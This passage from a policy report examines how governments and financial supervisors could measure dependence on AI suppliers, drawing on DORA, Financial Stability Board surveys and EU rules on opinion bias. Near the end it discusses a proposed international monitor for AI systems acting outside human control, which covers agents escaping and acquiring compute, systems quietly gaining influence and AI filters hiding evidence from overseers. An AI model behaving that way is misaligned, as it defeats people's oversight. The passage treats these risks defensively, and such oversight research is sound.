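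No institution seems to routinely collect some of the most useful records, including how long each agency would take to leave its supplier, how well its staff work without AI, how often they overrule the system, and which model each product contains. Nor does anyone keep a full record of the questions officials ask suppliers and the answers they get.

### How the EU supervises banks' technology suppliers

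Financial supervision has the most developed answer to the problem of missing records. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, usually called DORA, works in five steps:

1. Each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. As Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting* explains, the firm gives each supplier a rank, with lower numbers for those closest to it, and includes the subcontractors that underpin critical or important functions. A bank might list a chatbot vendor at rank 1, the developer of the vendor's model at rank 2 and a cloud company at rank 3.
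2. Three EU authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. The law on EUR-Lex gives four criteria: how much a large failure would disrupt financial services, how important the supplier's customers are, how far their critical functions rely on it, and how hard it would be to replace.
3. The authorities notify the supplier, which has six weeks to respond with a reasoned statement. They update the list of critical suppliers every year, and a supplier that is not on it can apply to join.
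4. One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's Lead Overseer. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, for example to contract terms that could create a single point of failure.
5. Financial firms prepare to leave. Article 28, which Springlex (2022) reproduces, requires an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The contract must also set a transition period, during which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves to a rival or takes the work in-house.

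The Lead Overseer cannot order a supplier to follow its recommendations, but it can publicise a refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend or end their use of the service. A supplier that withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of these providers in November 2025. The list had 19 suppliers, including cloud, data centre and network companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS as suppliers on the list. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on it.

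That may change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected specialist AI developers to come under direct supervision. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) links this to banks' growing dependence on AI. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank had warned in November that reliance on a few AI providers could expose banks to the same risks even if they used the technology for different tasks.

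DORA's first results concern technology failures, and outside suppliers caused about a third of them (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That is a good reason to supervise suppliers, but it doesn't measure dependence, because a bank can depend completely on a supplier that never fails. DORA's list of third parties includes some companies' EU subsidiaries, but regulators may still have limited control over the cloud providers behind them (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

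### What have financial supervisors found about AI?

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, has proposed indicators designed for AI. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 responses to a survey of its members. Most respondents collected data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year and none more often. Most of the surveys and reporting schemes they used were voluntary for firms.

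Supervisors had made the least progress on the questions closest to lock-in. Only a few tried to find out which AI services were critical, and they tended to rely on banks' own judgments. The report found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth whether banks could replace those services. Even basic counts were hard to compare, because some firms classed a bought model they had modified as "third-party" and others as "internally developed". Canada's register of government AI has a similar problem with its "in-house" label.

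The best figures come from British surveys, which found that outside companies implemented 33 per cent of AI uses in financial services in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. When firms named their model providers, the three most common accounted for 44 per cent of mentions, up from 18 per cent. But firms rated only about 16 per cent of the externally implemented uses as highly material. Dependence was therefore growing and becoming more concentrated, mostly in work that firms considered less important. The figures are now two years old, and the provider shares don't measure how much work each provider's model did.

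The report also cites a working paper that used ChatGPT outages as an accidental exit test. Trading volume and price swings changed when the chatbot was down, which suggests that some investors were relying on it. No bank had reported this dependence to a supervisor, but the researchers could find evidence of it without such reports.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board followed up with a consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It proposes 12 practices for financial firms on matters such as board oversight, model selection and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). Neither the consultation nor the earlier document is binding.

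### What would carry over to government?

Most of the board's indicators have an obvious equivalent in government:

| Question | Indicator for finance | Possible indicator for government |
|---|---|---|
| Is the service critical? | AI services in banks' plans for surviving a crisis | AI services without which benefits, tax or court work would stop |
| Is supply concentrated? | Critical services that depend on one provider or closely connected providers | Agencies whose products contain the same company's model |
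| Could users replace it? | Estimated cost and time to switch | Results of exit tests |
| How much is at stake? | Share of financial assets held by firms whose critical operations use outside AI | Share of claimants whose cases depend on outside AI |

A government could copy DORA's register almost unchanged. Its supply-chain ranks would show when several vendors were reselling one model, which invoices do not. The compulsory transition period would also help the benefits office, whose lawyer softened the bill partly because she feared the supplier might leave the market. A contract guaranteeing 18 more months of service would have given her less to fear, although a bankrupt supplier might be unable to honour it.

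Enforcement would be harder to copy from banking, because bank supervisors can fine banks, while an audit office can usually only criticise an agency and hope that the legislature acts. Ministers may also prefer not to know how dependent their departments are. The audit office is still the best candidate to hold the combined register, because it already has access to agencies' files and is usually independent of ministers. It would need AI specialists and a clause in every large contract allowing it to inspect the supplier's records.

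DORA is also aimed at a different danger, so its Lead Overseers check whether a supplier is secure, stays available and lets customers move their data. The benefits office's supplier could pass all three checks while the office went on softening bills to protect the supplier. To detect this, someone would have to compare the register with the office's advice on legislation, and banking supervisors have no reason to do that.

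### Do EU rules cover effects on opinion?

Tsirtsis and colleagues found consistent biases in AI editing tools and argue that such biases are still legal in the EU. They examined the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines.

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they train and test them, but it is unclear whether they must check for a slant in edited text. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a slight bias would qualify, because the Act's examples are more serious, such as illegal or false content. The Act has stricter rules for systems "intended" to influence votes, but a general writing assistant has no such purpose. The Act also requires labels on AI-generated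 text on matters of public interest, unless a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Digital Services Act looks more promising. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their effects on civic discourse and elections, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues think a judge might want proof that biased edits cause such effects. Researchers might need the platform's data to find that proof, so the platform could avoid the duty as long as nobody outside the platform had the data.

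Their reading may be too pessimistic. The Digital Services Act covers "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so a regulator might not have to wait for proof of harm. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, including attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. But the code is voluntary, and because it concerns strategic distortion, it would probably miss a bias that nobody intended.

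Enforcement has been uneven. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that platforms had withdrawn from a commitment to support data access for researchers, but the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A narrow rule could require large platforms to test their AI editing and summarising tools on both sides of contested issues, and to publish the results along with dated copies of the tools' instructions. This would close much of the gap without requiring proof about voters.

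### What would the White House accord's auditors examine?

The United States has taken a voluntary approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies are to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

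The deadlines suggest that the auditors will mainly examine how a company controls its own systems. That could still be useful here, because an auditor inside the company could check things outsiders can rarely see, such as who is allowed to change a chatbot's instructions, whether the company records each change, and whether anyone has tested its models for hidden loyalties. But even if the company's controls were excellent, a benefits office could lose the ability to work without its product, and an auditor who visited only the company would not find out.

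Another difficulty is who pays the auditor. Bond issuers pay the credit rating agencies, and critics have blamed this arrangement for generous ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An AI company that hires its own auditor gives the auditor a similar incentive to be lenient. A public body could instead assign auditors from an approved list and charge the companies for the work.

### An independent international monitor

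Bollinger and colleagues want a new international body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. It would be independent of governments and AI companies and would share warnings before a problem became irreversible, but it would not regulate anyone or respond to emergencies. Universities, safety institutes, campaign groups and individual investigators could contribute, mostly using public sources such as company filings, developer forums and satellite images of data centres.

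The proposal borrows from two existing arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses public information to supplement its nuclear inspections, and disease surveillance combines reports from many local observers. The monitor would likewise collect reports of small incidents, such as when a coding agent caused an outage at Amazon, because they may be early signs of something worse.

Most of the money would come from philanthropic foundations, with limits on the share any one donor or region could provide. Governments could contribute jointly. The monitor would refuse money from AI companies, including donations through intermediary funds, but could accept access to their models under written agreements. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that foundations are not accountable to voters, that most AI safety donors are in the United States and Britain, and that donors can lose interest.

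The monitor's main weakness is that it could not compel anyone to give it data. Bollinger and colleagues expect it to work best on an agent that escapes and acquires computing power, since this leaves traces on public systems. They expect much less of it when an authorised system slowly gains influence inside an institution, the case that matters most here. A national audit office could find out far more about the benefits office. The monitor would be more useful for comparing countries, because no national auditor can see that ministries in 20 capitals all use the same model. To make up for the monitor's limited access, Bollinger and colleagues also want laws that require companies to report AI incidents and give designated overseers access to private records.

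### What if the overseers depend on AI too?

Bollinger and colleagues consider AI necessary for monitoring because people could not read so much material quickly enough. They distinguish AI that sorts evidence for human analysts from AI that makes the decisions. The distinction is sensible, but it could be hard to maintain in practice. The ministry in their own imaginary case began with a system that was only supposed to help. An analyst who sees only the reports an AI system has selected also cannot notice what it left out.

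Regular checks of the reports an AI system discards would help. If a system discards 100,000 reports and analysts find nothing important in a random sample of 300, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the discarded reports are important (3 ÷ 300). That could still be 1,000 reports, so a cautious overseer would have analysts read more. The overseer could also plant known cases among the reports, and run its own exit test by having analysts work without AI for a week.

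An overseer can avoid an obvious conflict of interest by using a model from a company it is not investigating, but models from different developers often share biases. If the overseer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no supplier can withdraw or secretly change it.

### Could monitoring opinion threaten privacy and free speech?

An overseer trying to link opinions to AI use might want records of what people ask chatbots and how they vote. A government could misuse these records, and people who knew about them might stop asking sensitive questions. Officials could also dismiss an unwelcome opinion as the product of a biased chatbot.

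The safest approach is to test AI systems instead of watching their users. Auditors can find a slant without reading anyone's conversations, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did by asking Grok to explain public posts. If an overseer needs opinion data, it can use panels of volunteers, remove their names and publish only group results. It should also keep the data away from the police and political parties.

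French law limits Viginum, the country's foreign-interference agency, to analysing publicly accessible content for signs of hidden foreign campaigns, and an ethics and scientific committee reviews its activities. These limits protect domestic debate but also prevent the agency from investigating an ordinary supplier.

An overseer of AI's effects on opinion should have no power to order companies to remove lawful speech, or to pressure them informally to do so. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several social media users accused American officials of putting such pressure on platforms. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had acted unlawfully. Such disputes would be easier to settle if the overseer published every request it made to a company.

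### Could a government use suspicion against companies it dislikes?

A finding that agencies depend too heavily on a supplier would give a government hostile to that supplier a respectable reason to punish it. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over how the military could use Claude, and judges have disagreed about whether this was lawful. Whatever the final ruling, other suppliers have reason to wonder whether such a label reflects a real risk or a dispute with the government. Rival suppliers could also exploit the process by reporting one another.

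DORA has several protections against this. Its criteria are in the law and apply to every supplier, and a supplier can reply before the authorities decide. Being on the list means many important firms rely on a supplier, not that it has done anything wrong. An overseer of government AI could use the same neutral wording. It should also apply each test to the supplier's main rivals, publish its reasons and allow an appeal to a court. The people who assess dependence should not also negotiate contracts with the company or make policy on it.

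Such procedures take time, and a supplier could use appeals to delay action while agencies became more dependent on it. The overseer should therefore be able to request data and run tests during an appeal, and should have to wait for the outcome only if it wants to restrict the supplier's sales.

### Matching the response to the evidence

An overseer needs little evidence to take steps that take little work and can be reversed. It can ask for data after a single weak sign, even though most such signs are false alarms, because a wrong guess wastes a few days of an agency's work. It needs much more evidence to restrict a company's business.

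| Evidence | Response | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| One weak sign, such as a contract that keeps growing | Ask the agency and supplier for data, without publicity | The data support an ordinary explanation |
| Two signs that are unlikely to share the same error | Interview staff, inspect the contracts and plant errors | Staff can still judge and refuse the system's work |
| Staff cannot judge the work, or nobody can say how to leave | Run an exit test | The agency recovers within the time set in advance |
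| The agency fails the exit test | Agree a plan to train staff and prepare an alternative | The agency passes a second test |
| The agency fails again, or the supplier obstructs the plan | Limit new contracts and new uses for a fixed period | The agency passes, or the supplier cooperates |

In the earlier example of 1,000 supplier relationships, the first step would mean 107 requests for data. About 16 relationships would go on to the second step if the second indicator's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, and more would if the two tended to be wrong about the same relationships. Few agencies should reach an exit test, which is the first step that could seriously disrupt their work.

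Evidence of a biased system calls for different measures. The overseer would first ask the company to explain the bias. It would then publish the test results, and then require a correction and a new test. Meanwhile, an agency could stop using the system for the affected task.

The last step in the table should apply only to new work. If the benefits office failed two exit tests, cutting off its system would delay payments to claimants who had done nothing wrong. The audit office could recommend that the legislature bar the benefits office from giving the system new tasks, such as fraud investigations, for 12 months. The letters would still go out, and the benefits office would spend the year training caseworkers and testing a rival product. The limit would then expire unless the audit office produced new evidence for renewing it.
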